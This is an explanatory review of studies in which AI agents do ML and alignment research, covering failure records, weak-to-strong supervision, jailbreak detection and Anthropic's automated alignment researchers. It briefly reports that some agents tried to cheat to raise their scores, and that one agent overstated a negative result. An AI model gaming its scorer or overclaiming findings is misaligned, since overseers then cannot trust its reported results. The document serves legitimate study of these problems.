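Unsuitable settings can also make a good method look bad. Different optimisers work best at different learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. In the spring runs, agents did not always adjust the learning rate before judging a new optimiser, and Prime Intellect thinks they dropped some promising directions too soon, such as SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo.

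SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes, which took 2,930 and 2,950 steps. The first tests may still have been right, because the later recipes applied SOAP to only some of the weights and drew on newer human work. But an entry that simply called SOAP a failure would have been misleading. K3's later rejection also applied only to the recipe it had tested.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sometimes stopped spring runs before the learning rate had finished its planned decline. The loss often falls during this final phase, so a method could look worse than it would have after a complete run.

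### When an old result stops applying

A well-executed test can go out of date when the rest of the method changes. Opus 5 had set aside tuning β₂, a setting that controls how quickly the optimiser discounts the size of past gradients. It tried again after changing other parts of its recipe, and the tuning produced a new record. The earlier result could still have been correct for the old recipe.

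Successes go out of date too. K3 removed two components that had contributed to its previous record, after a new form of normalisation made them useless. In the spring, a round of removing components and readjusting settings had improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps, because some of the components were harmful.

Testing changes one at a time can also miss useful combinations. When individual changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs and found some in which each change made the result worse alone but the two together improved it. A list with one entry per change would have shown both as failures. One of Fable 5's late retests led to an improvement of 31 steps.

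Retesting took little time in this setting. Fable 5's best run completed 811 experiments in 8.7 days, or about one every 15 minutes, and each ended with a clear score. An agent working on a question that requires weeks of data collection could not retest old results so freely, and would need a specific reason to think that a change in conditions mattered.

Prime Intellect calls retesting one of the keys to the stronger models' success, but it did not run the same model with and without retesting. Fable 5 and Opus 5 may also have been better at other parts of the task. Two runs of the same model with the same software could differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours, and the company usually started at least three runs and continued the most promising. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, although the 200-step gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 is harder to attribute to variation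 between runs.

### How far a negative result reaches

Trehan and Chopra's fourth project kept its conclusion close to what it had tested. It aimed to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. The agents expected such prompts to create a conflict inside the model, so that repeated answers to the same prompt would vary in meaning. They measured this with semantic entropy:

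H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in the i-th group of answers with similar meanings. Five refusals give an entropy of 0. Two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive answer give about 1.05, using natural logarithms. That would suggest a jailbreak.

One project proposed a detector that treated a prompt as safe when a model's responses to it had low entropy, meaning they varied little. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. Most of the misses occurred because well-aligned models refuse in nearly the same words every time. After the first test failed, the agent responsible for revisions changed the project's aim from proposing the detector to explaining why it did not work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions.

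The paper limits its conclusion to the version of semantic entropy it tested. Simpler measures of how much the answers varied performed better, so the experiment does not rule out the general approach. A consistent refusal also means the attack did not work, so many of the missed prompts might have done no harm. People helped the agents reach this careful result by noticing degenerate outputs that the agents had not flagged and toning down exaggerated claims in the drafts.

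One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents drew a much broader conclusion. It was working on tabular prior-fitted networks (PFNs), models that take table rows with known answers and predict the answers for new rows without retraining. A PFN's accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows differ from those with known answers. The agent had to design a way to detect this drop without the correct answers for the new rows, using features specific to PFNs.

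The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a negative-result paper. According to the review by Viet Nguyen, lead author of the original study, the paper made two main negative claims that need very different kinds of support.

One claim was that a detector cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and answers if the inputs stay the same. This is true of any detector that uses only the inputs, because without the new answers it receives the same kind of data before and after the change.

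The other claim concerned changes in the inputs. The agent had tried several signals from inside the network, including the network's attention to the labelled rows. None had beaten methods that used only the network's predictions, so the agent concluded that internal signals offered no advantage. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, but agreed from experience that those signals do not work. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised nearly the same objection, that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim. A record of the signals tried and the data used to test them would have been accurate and useful.

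Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, have since presented a counterexample called CALD. It briefly retrains the final part of the network, the decoder, to minimise

L = L_anchor + βL_eval

The first term is the error on a set of familiar rows with known answers. The second is small when the network's predictions for the new rows differ from its original ones. β, normally 1, sets the balance between the two terms. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, the two goals conflict, and the error on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the goals interfere less, and that error falls. CALD repeats the procedure on batches known to be normal, and raises an alarm when a new batch produces an unusually low error on the familiar rows.

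On TabICL, one of the two PFNs tested, CALD flagged at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of the seven datasets where accuracy dropped substantially, and 71% in the seventh. It also raised an alarm on almost every batch in two datasets where the shift did little harm. Overall, it balanced correct and false alarms better than the 15 methods it was compared with. CALD does not detect changes that leave the inputs the same, so its results are consistent with the agent's other negative claim.

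Kirgis and colleagues note that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which may have pushed it towards a negative result. The agent could still have reported which signals failed and left the question open, so the requirement does not explain why its claim was so broad. But an agent that must give a conclusion has a reason to turn "I have not found a way" into "there is no way". Letting it mark a question as unresolved would remove that reason.

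### Dropping ideas early and projects late

Kirgis and colleagues' two main agents quickly abandoned individual ideas, then kept working on the resulting project long after the evidence was against it.

The other agent studied whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. It planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. It had hoped to show that training a trait would also affect untrained behaviour, but dropped this goal after one early test found no effect. David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, thought the agent failed to produce the harmful behaviours it wanted to study largely because its training data was small and improvised. These behaviours are hard to elicit in any case, so their absence was weak evidence about the broader idea.

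The agent then repeated its negative finding on larger models, which used more computing power but didn't fix the original test. A later comparison with a rival method, this time with equal training budgets, overturned the paper's main claim, but the agent did not start again. Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ..."

The PFN agent also kept the same general direction after its first 14 hours. Both agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for feedback, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and running more checks. They could have made a fresh start by launching new agents without the history of the failed approach, but rarely did. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

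The human reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the PFN paper 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems themselves, so engineering did not cause the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating, and the agents openly withdrew attractive claims that their results did not support. Even an agent that is honest about every failed experiment can draw the wrong conclusion from them.

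The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Nguyen was also developing a competing method, although CALD's results are a stronger test of the agent's claim than any reviewer's opinion. A software bug forced the PFN agent to restart 14 times and the other agent five times, each time with a short summary of its progress, which may have made it harder to reconsider early decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study.

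Kirgis and colleagues repeated the PFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems, but this agent used its resources differently. It used its entire budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for properly testing its best candidate. Exploring more does not solve the problem if the agent cannot tell when to stop.

The AI reviewers saw only papers that the human experts also rejected, so the study cannot show whether they recognise poor research or reject everything. If they reject everything, an agent that restarts a project after a certain number of bad reviews would abandon good projects too.

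## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In two studies published in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave teams of AI agents alignment problems to solve. The agents in a team shared their results as they worked, so each could see what the others had tried, including what had failed. Few human researchers have this kind of access to each other's work. In the second study, the researchers removed parts of the shared material to see whether the agents did worse.

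### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels training examples and makes many mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train a larger model on those labels so that it performs as well as it would have with correct ones. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

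The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the performance of the small model, "ceiling" is the performance of the large model after training on correct labels, and "method" is the large model's performance after training with the method being tested. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the large model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. PGR is negative if the large model performs worse than the small one.

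The agents worked on a task in which a model has to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the winning method may partly fit the test data. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the large model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for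 code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the model was too weak, because they only had it choose between two answers without reasoning first. Their account is a good template for a failure record, since it describes the method, the setting, the suspected cause and the alternatives they had not tried. An entry that said only "does not work at production scale" could easily lead others to rule out a method that might work.

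### What happened without different starting points

Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment. The agents shared a forum for findings and a storage system for code, and a remote server scored their predictions. The researchers kept the forum and the code outside the agents' environments so that no agent could accidentally delete them.

In the main run, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools to examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents received no suggestions. To compare the teams, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the families being explored at each moment. The entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if nine agents work on nine different families, and about 0.76 bits if seven work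 on one family and two on another.

The agents without separate starting points soon settled on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than the agents with separate starting points and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic reports that this was still almost three times the human baseline. The comparison involved only one team of each kind, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

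Sharing findings did not stop the agents from converging on similar methods. It may even have encouraged them to converge, because a forum that shows which method is performing best gives every agent the same reason to switch to it. A post about a failed approach could steer agents away from a family of methods that many were already trying, provided that the post is correct and they read it. Wen and colleagues did not measure either effect.

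### Lessons from building the system

Wen and colleagues also describe lessons from developing the agents. They give no figures for these lessons and did not test them at full scale, but they saw the same patterns across many runs.

In one early version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse than giving agents a vague direction. Many of the ideas belonged to the same few families, and many that sounded principled didn't work. An agent that develops its ideas as it goes can run a small test first and change course if the result is bad. With a fixed list, it may spend computing time on ideas that an early test would have ruled out. This fits the Stanford result that experts' ratings of unexecuted ideas barely predicted how the projects turned out. A failure record could have removed only the ideas that someone had already tried,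 and nobody knows how many there were.

The researchers tried three ways of sharing findings between agents:

- a database that agents searched by keyword
- a remote search tool designed to let agents explore the database more deeply
- a full copy of all the findings in each agent's own workspace

The local copies worked best. Agents using the remote tool still mostly wrote keyword-like queries, while those with a local copy could browse and find results they would not have searched for. This matters especially for failures, because an agent about to repeat a failed approach has no indication that there is a failure to look up. A few days of findings from nine agents are easy to copy, but a record covering a whole research field would be much larger, and agents would have to choose which parts to read.

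Wen and colleagues also explain why a list of scores is a poor record. They compare their agents with evolutionary search, which automatically keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores. If a method gets a negative PGR because its training became unstable, evolutionary search might abandon the whole direction, while an agent could read the training logs, correct the settings and try again. This example is hypothetical, but Kimi K3's repair of SOAP in the nanoGPT speedrun followed the same steps up to the final verdict.

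### Success where the researchers expected failure

The agents succeeded in many research directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One published method, with a PGR of 0.68, first trains the large model on the half of the examples that the small model is most confident about, then on the full set with smaller adjustments. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the large model already groups them internally. A third, with a PGR of 0.93, revives an older technique for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to truth.

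The researchers do not say which of these they had doubted or how many predictions they had made, so nobody can calculate their error rate. Even so, an expert's doubt is much weaker evidence than a failed test. If Wen and colleagues had told the agents to avoid the approaches they doubted, the agents might have skipped some productive directions.

Methods based on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, mostly failed, as did methods based on in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limited abilities of the small models they used, and think both might work on more capable ones. They also warn that an idea that relies on a strong model's abilities may fail on a weak one. A record of either kind of failure would therefore need to name the models. The researchers want to keep their agents' full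 logs, partly so that others can search them for failures.

### A second study with ten problems

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from one problem to ten. The "alignment failures" in the title are these ten problems, each a kind of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure. They include sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user, and deception, where a model under pressure states something it knows to be false.

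Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. They looked for training methods that made a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, behave better. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not use training data written by a stronger model. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

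For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean across the three to five benchmarks for the problem and called the result "safety headroom closed". If any benchmark did not improve, the score was zero. A method that closed 60%, 50% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 14%.

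This rule rewards methods that work broadly, but it makes a score of zero hard to interpret, because the method may have done nothing or may have helped a lot on two benchmarks and not on the third. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The evaluator gave the agents separate results for each benchmark, and a record of failed methods would need to include them.

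The best method for each problem closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores by cheating, and the researchers excluded the attempts they found.

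Results at production scale were more encouraging than in the first study. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent developed its solution on the production model, so nobody had to transfer a method from a much smaller one.

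### What the agents could look up

Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with no memory of the last one except what it or others had written down. Four sources provided that information:

| Source | Contents | Information about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Literature survey | A guide to each relevant published method | When a method would or would not help |
| Forum | Every result, with a copy of the code | Methods that scored badly, alongside successes |
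| Leaderboard | All methods, ranked by score | Low scores, without causes |
| Memory file | What one agent had tried and how it scored | The agent's own poor results |

Before the research agents started, four "librarian" agents wrote the literature survey. The first covered general safety training methods, the second methods for the particular problem, the third why the problem arises and how measurements of it can mislead, and the fourth recent related work. For each method, a librarian wrote an entry with the main idea, when it would help, and a recipe detailed enough to reproduce it. The research agents could add entries while they worked. One working on sycophancy added a guide to a training technique that helps a model keep its general abilities, and noted that it would be useful for models of about 2 billion parameters whose abilities had declined.

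These entries resemble a failure record in that they include limits as well as instructions. But the survey mostly described published methods, so it has the same publication bias as the literature.

Each agent also had to write a short paper about its method before training began. The paper explained the idea, cited at least five earlier works and listed the settings, but contained no results. An automated monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. After approval, the agent could not change the paper and posted it with the method's score.

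This addresses the implementation drift that Trehan and Chopra observed, where a coding agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one. If a method scored badly, readers could be fairly confident that the code had tested what the paper described. But the system did not require a diagnosis of why a method had failed.

### Convergence on published methods

For each problem, the agents mostly settled on one training approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, where a model takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

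The agents were not repeating failures, because earlier researchers had reported that these techniques worked, and the agents improved on them. The agents also had to cite related work, so this differs from the unacknowledged borrowing that Gupta and Pruthi found. On jailbreaks, and on a problem where models hide their uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

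Different starting points had helped in the first study. Chen and colleagues tested something similar on jailbreaks, with seven runs each for teams that started with five different human ideas, one shared human idea, or none. The teams with five ideas were more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, and no kind did clearly better.

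The two results are not directly comparable, because Wen and colleagues gave vague suggestions while Chen and colleagues gave detailed proposals. The agents in the second study could also read a survey of methods already known to work. When such methods exist, it may make sense for a team to converge on them quickly.

Later attempts often added little. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. In a separate week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents made 112 more submissions after finding their best method, without improving on it. Chen and colleagues did not sort these submissions by cause, so some could be dead ends, others unlucky tests of good ideas or small variations that made no difference.

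One set of restricted runs produced a clearer negative result. When the researchers limited agents working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the headroom if agents could construct any training examples, and 6.0% if they could use only unmodified public datasets. Unrestricted agents reached 26.4%. The researchers then let a new team construct its own examples and add a term that trains the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. This team reached 18.7%.

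Self-generated examples seemed to have no value in the first restricted run, but they were probably useful once the training objective changed. The entry "Self-generated data does not reduce sycophancy" would therefore be misleading in a failure record unless it specified supervised fine-tuning. Even the narrower claim is tentative, because each version was a single run on one small model.

### A filter for surprising ideas

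Chen and colleagues also tried to push agents away from obvious methods by running new teams on sycophancy and power seeking, whose proposals had to pass a novelty judge before training. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, scored each idea's novelty from 1 to 100, based on whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably think of it. Only ideas scoring above 60 passed. A rejected proposal used up one attempt, and the agent could try again as often as it liked.

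The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The filter almost guaranteed an increase by blocking ideas with low scores. The benchmark results are more informative, and there the surprising methods beat the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In the nanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, no idea that passed Prime Intellect's novelty check had beaten the baseline.

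The results were mixed on Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour from another. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and only slightly better than no training. With one filtered run per problem, the difference could be due to chance.

The judge was instructed to compare each idea's central mechanism with published research and not to consider whether the method works. Like other novelty checks, this comparison could not detect repeats of unpublished failures.

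### The comparison with human ideas

Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas, trained each one with three random seeds and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results for each problem. The table shows the best human idea that passed the checks on general abilities, and the best method from the agents' main run.

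| Problem | Human ideas | Headroom closed by best human idea | Headroom closed by best agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% | 79% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0% | 41% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

The agents scored higher than the researchers on every problem, but they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. The agents' figures are also the best of roughly 150 methods per problem, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

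For the same reason, the zeros are weak evidence of whether the human ideas could work. One untuned attempt is a poor test of an approach, especially under a scoring rule that gives no credit for partial success. The only human idea for power seeking would have scored 23% if it had not failed a check on general abilities. Adjusting the settings might have fixed that.

The best human idea for reducing deception and the best agent method were essentially the same: train the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally, with its own honest answers as the target. People and agents can evidently arrive at very similar methods from the same literature.

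The human proposal also made sensible use of a published negative result. Its author avoided preference optimisation, citing a paper by Razin and colleagues in which training on a small set of preferences cut a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The idea did well. But preference optimisation was the main method behind the agents' progress on power seeking, and they switched to it on two other problems because it scored better. A general rule against preference optimisation on small datasets would have deprived them of a useful method.

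In another comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams one human idea each as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The researchers had contributed methods they believed in, and the study did not collect methods they had tried without success, so the comparison did not test whether experts' knowledge of failures would help the agents.

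### Removing the forum and the survey

The most direct evidence about shared records comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for ways to reduce sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model under four conditions, and compared the best score each condition reached within the first 150 methods.

| Condition | Forum and leaderboard | Literature survey | Internet | Headroom closed |
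|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No forum | No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Survey without internet | Yes | Yes, prepared in advance | No | 29.4% |
| Neither survey nor internet | Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Without the forum and leaderboard, the agents could no longer see one another's results, and the headroom closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The researchers tested the survey's effect without internet access, since agents with access could have found the same papers themselves. Without the survey, the headroom closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. These are relative drops of about 27% for the forum and 30% for the survey.

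These differences are large enough to matter if they are real, but each condition was a single run. The agents did best with a survey and no internet, 6.1 points better than with the full system. Internet access might distract agents a little, but it is hard to see why losing it would help that much. If the 6.1 points are mostly chance, the 6.2 points lost without the forum could be chance too. Chen and colleagues report that results varied by more than these gaps when they repeated a condition, and they call the findings suggestive.

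The forum could have helped agents in three ways. An agent could copy the code of the best method so far and improve it, avoid testing something another agent was already working on, or see that an approach had scored badly and avoid it. Only the last benefit depends on a record of failures. The experiment removed all three together, and the researchers did not count how often agents repeated one another's unsuccessful methods.

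The survey is even less informative about failures. Its entries were mostly recipes for methods that had worked, with some notes on when those methods would fail. If the survey really added almost nine points, most of that gain may have come from knowing what to do.

Every agent also appears to have kept its memory file, a private list of what it had tried and how each attempt had scored, in all four conditions. Even the agents without the forum could therefore avoid their own earlier failures. The ablation tested whether agents benefit from one another's results and from a summary of the literature, but it did not compare agents with and without a record of failures.

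To isolate the effect of failure records, the researchers would need to compare at least four versions of the forum: one empty, one with only successes, one with only failures, and one with both. They would also have to count repeated failures, because the records might prevent many wasted experiments without raising the best score.

Such a test would require many runs. Suppose the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

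n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 / 6)² ≈ 16

runs for each condition, or 64 in total. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report for each agent, a run with five agents for 48 hours costs up to $960 in model use. The whole test would cost about $61,000, plus the computing time for training. That is more than three times the cost of the first study's main run, but still affordable for a large AI company.

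### Problems without a reliable score

Both studies used problems with automatic scores, which make it fairly easy to see that a method has failed. Much alignment research lacks such scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many important tasks are hard for people to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. They worry mainly about false confidence that a system is safe. Records of failure could contain such errors too, because an agent might wrongly reject an approach with no benchmark to reveal the mistake.

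Keeping everything the agents write does not solve this problem, because people who read a complete log may still get the wrong idea of what failed and why. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies of automated alignment research at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read through the logs often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

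## Tests of giving agents a written record of failures

Chen and colleagues' ablation could not separate the value of recorded failures from that of recorded successes, because the agents' forum contained both. Wang (2026) compared the two directly in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. The results favour recording failures, but the tests were very small, and the failure records also contained advice on what to do instead.

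### How Wang's bank of failures works

When a research agent's attempt fails, a separate agent called the curator reads the code, output and notes, writes a record of the failure, and adds it to a shared bank. Wang separates the two roles because an agent that has just failed may describe the attempt as a near miss. The records are short enough for the whole bank to fit in the next agent's prompt, so that agent doesn't have to guess what to search for.

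Each record describes in free text what the agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. The curator must also classify the failure by choosing from fixed lists:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Type | Implementation, communication or method; in the equation-solving test also hypothesis or measurement |
| Scope | Local, limited to certain conditions, or general |
| Degree | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, caused by an artefact, or overclaimed |
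| Recommended action | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim, or abandon the route |
| Risk | Low (something left out), medium (drift from the goal), or high (false progress) |

The lists let the curator label bugs and narrow failures as such, which should help prevent false dead ends. Wang does not report checking whether the curator chose the right values.

Before its next experiment, the research agent must adopt or reject each record and give a reason that refers to the specific failure. Anyone reading the logs can then see which records influenced the plan.

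A record from the coding test shows what this looks like in practice. Task 072 was to convert one person's EEG signals (recordings of electrical activity in the brain) into another's. The agent tried three times to train a U-Net, a kind of neural network. The curator's record contained the following information:

| Part of the record | Content for task 072 |
|---|---|
| Routes tried | A U-Net with about 7,800 training steps; one with larger batches and about 260 steps; a smaller U-Net |
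| Outcome | All three ran out of time |
| Diagnosis | One shared cause: too much computation for an ordinary processor |
| Recommended alternative | Linear regression, solved directly for each of the 17 EEG channels |

A new agent that saw only this record followed the recommendation and passed. The curator had recognised that three attempts all used the same approach, whereas the agent reading raw error output had kept adjusting the same network.

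U-Nets may still work for this task, however. All three attempts timed out, so they don't show how accurate a trained network would be, and someone with a graphics processor could reasonably try again. The success also depended on the suggested alternative. An agent told only to find a fast method might have thought of linear regression too, but Wang did not test advice without a failure record.

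### The coding test

Wang used ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific coding tasks drawn from published papers, and kept the 38 that a program can grade reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted them under five conditions. Wang reports percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of tasks:

| Condition | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Memory given to the next attempt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
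| First attempt | 12 | 31.6% | None |
| Plain retry | 12 | 31.6% | None |
| Retry with one record of one failure | 14 | 36.8% | 296 |
| Three rounds with raw feedback | 17 | 44.7% | 1,109 |
| Retry with one record of three failures | 18 | 47.4% | 795 |

Adding one record to a retry therefore gained two tasks, and a record of three failures beat three rounds of raw feedback by one task. For a pass rate of 44.7% on 38 tasks, the standard error is

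√(0.447 × 0.553 / 38) ≈ 0.08

This is 8 percentage points, or about three tasks. Comparing conditions on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, but one lucky run could still produce a one-task gap.

The last two conditions also differ in the number of attempts, with three for the agent with raw feedback and four for the agent with the longer record. A record of three failures exists only for tasks where all three attempts failed, so the 18 passes are probably the 17 tasks the agent had already solved with raw feedback plus task 072. A fairer test would also give the agent with raw feedback a fourth attempt at the 21 tasks it failed.

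Wang states in the abstract that the bank uses fewer tokens than the baselines, which is true of the memory passed to the next agent but not always of the whole process. The median task took about 56,000 tokens with raw feedback, 53,000 with a record of one failure and 101,000 with a record of three. About 27,000 of the 101,000 were used to write the record. As Wang points out, the extra tokens are easier to justify when several agents use the same record.

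### The equation-solving test

Wang's other main test asked whether records from some problems help with new ones, which is closer to how a research team would use them. The problems concerned a recently proposed system of equations called Burgers-swept-KdV (BKdV), in which a current u interacts with a wave v:

uₜ + 3uuₓ = −∂ₓ(3v² + γvₓₓ)

vₜ + 6vvₓ + γvₓₓₓ = −∂ₓ(uv)

The subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time t and position x. The parameter γ controls dispersion, which makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds. The current can form a bore, which is a moving step, and the wave can form solitons, which are isolated pulses that keep their shape. A simulation has to handle both without producing false oscillations at the step.

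Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first tested numerical methods on BKdV and several simpler systems. They left a bank of 15 positive and 43 negative records. New agents then had up to three rounds for each of three problems:

| Records available | Does a disturbed soliton survive? | Does a smooth wave packet split into solitons? | What happens when a soliton meets a bore? | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
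| None | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | Failed | Failed | Solved | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | Solved | Solved | Solved | 3 of 3 |
| Both | Solved | Solved | Solved | 3 of 3 |

Wang's explanation is that a record of success encourages an agent to reuse a method on a related problem where it may not work, while a record of failure shows where the method breaks. For example, one record in the bank gave a range of artificial damping that was safe for smooth waves, and another showed that this damping was about 13 orders of magnitude too weak for a bore. In the bore problem, the agent with only failure records rejected the weak setting and succeeded in its second round.

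But the failure record the agent used also included a setting that worked. According to the agent's log, a viscosity of 0.05 had passed on the same bore. An agent with both kinds of record described the same finding as positive guidance. The test therefore compared records that the curator had labelled differently, not pure successes with pure failures. There were also almost three times as many failure records as success records. A cleaner test would use equal amounts of each and remove working solutions from the failure records.

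The pass criteria also depended partly on the bank. Wang used an earlier result to decide how much a disturbed soliton could shrink and still count as surviving. The final criterion required it to keep at least a quarter of its height, but the minimum in one agent's log is half, so the threshold may have changed during the study. That agent would have failed under either threshold because its soliton had broken into five or six peaks.

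Three runs had no bank, and three had a bank containing only failures. If the bank made no difference and exactly three of these six runs were going to succeed, the chance that all three would be the ones with failures is 1 in 20. This is suggestive, but Wang compared several conditions and ran each once. The logs are better evidence that agents can use such records to choose experiments than the scores are of how much the records help.

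Wang then tried a bank from BKdV on a different system, Burgers-NLS, which couples a similar current to another kind of wave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of four problems without a bank, two with the BKdV bank, and three with a bank built for the new system. It also solved three with the two banks combined, but failed on one problem that it had solved with the BKdV bank alone.

The transferred bank held 10 positive and 20 negative records, so this result does not isolate the effect of recorded failures. The BKdV bank also misled the agent on the wave-packet problem, where the agent chose a family of methods that had worked for BKdV but made disturbances grow in the new system. The agent without a bank had failed this problem too, so the misleading record did not prevent a solution that the agent would otherwise have found.

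### When a record holds an agent back

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), a separate team from ClaimNov's, ran a longer test and found that failure records helped some agents and held others back. Their paper, *The Last Human-Written Paper*, proposes publishing research as a structured package for AI agents that includes code, results and dead ends. Each dead end comes with the original hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.

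The test used five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended AI research problems with automatic scores. For each task, two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from the same reference solution and had up to eight hours and $50 to improve it. One read a summary written like an ordinary paper, while the other had a package that also included a record of earlier agents' attempts, with their dead ends, partial successes and practical advice. The researchers removed every attempt that had beaten the reference solution so the agent could not copy a better answer.

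The agent with the record made useful progress earlier on all five tasks and finished with the better score on three. In a task that involved generating Rust code, it started building a library of ready-made solutions after 9 minutes, while the other agent found the same idea only after 395 minutes.

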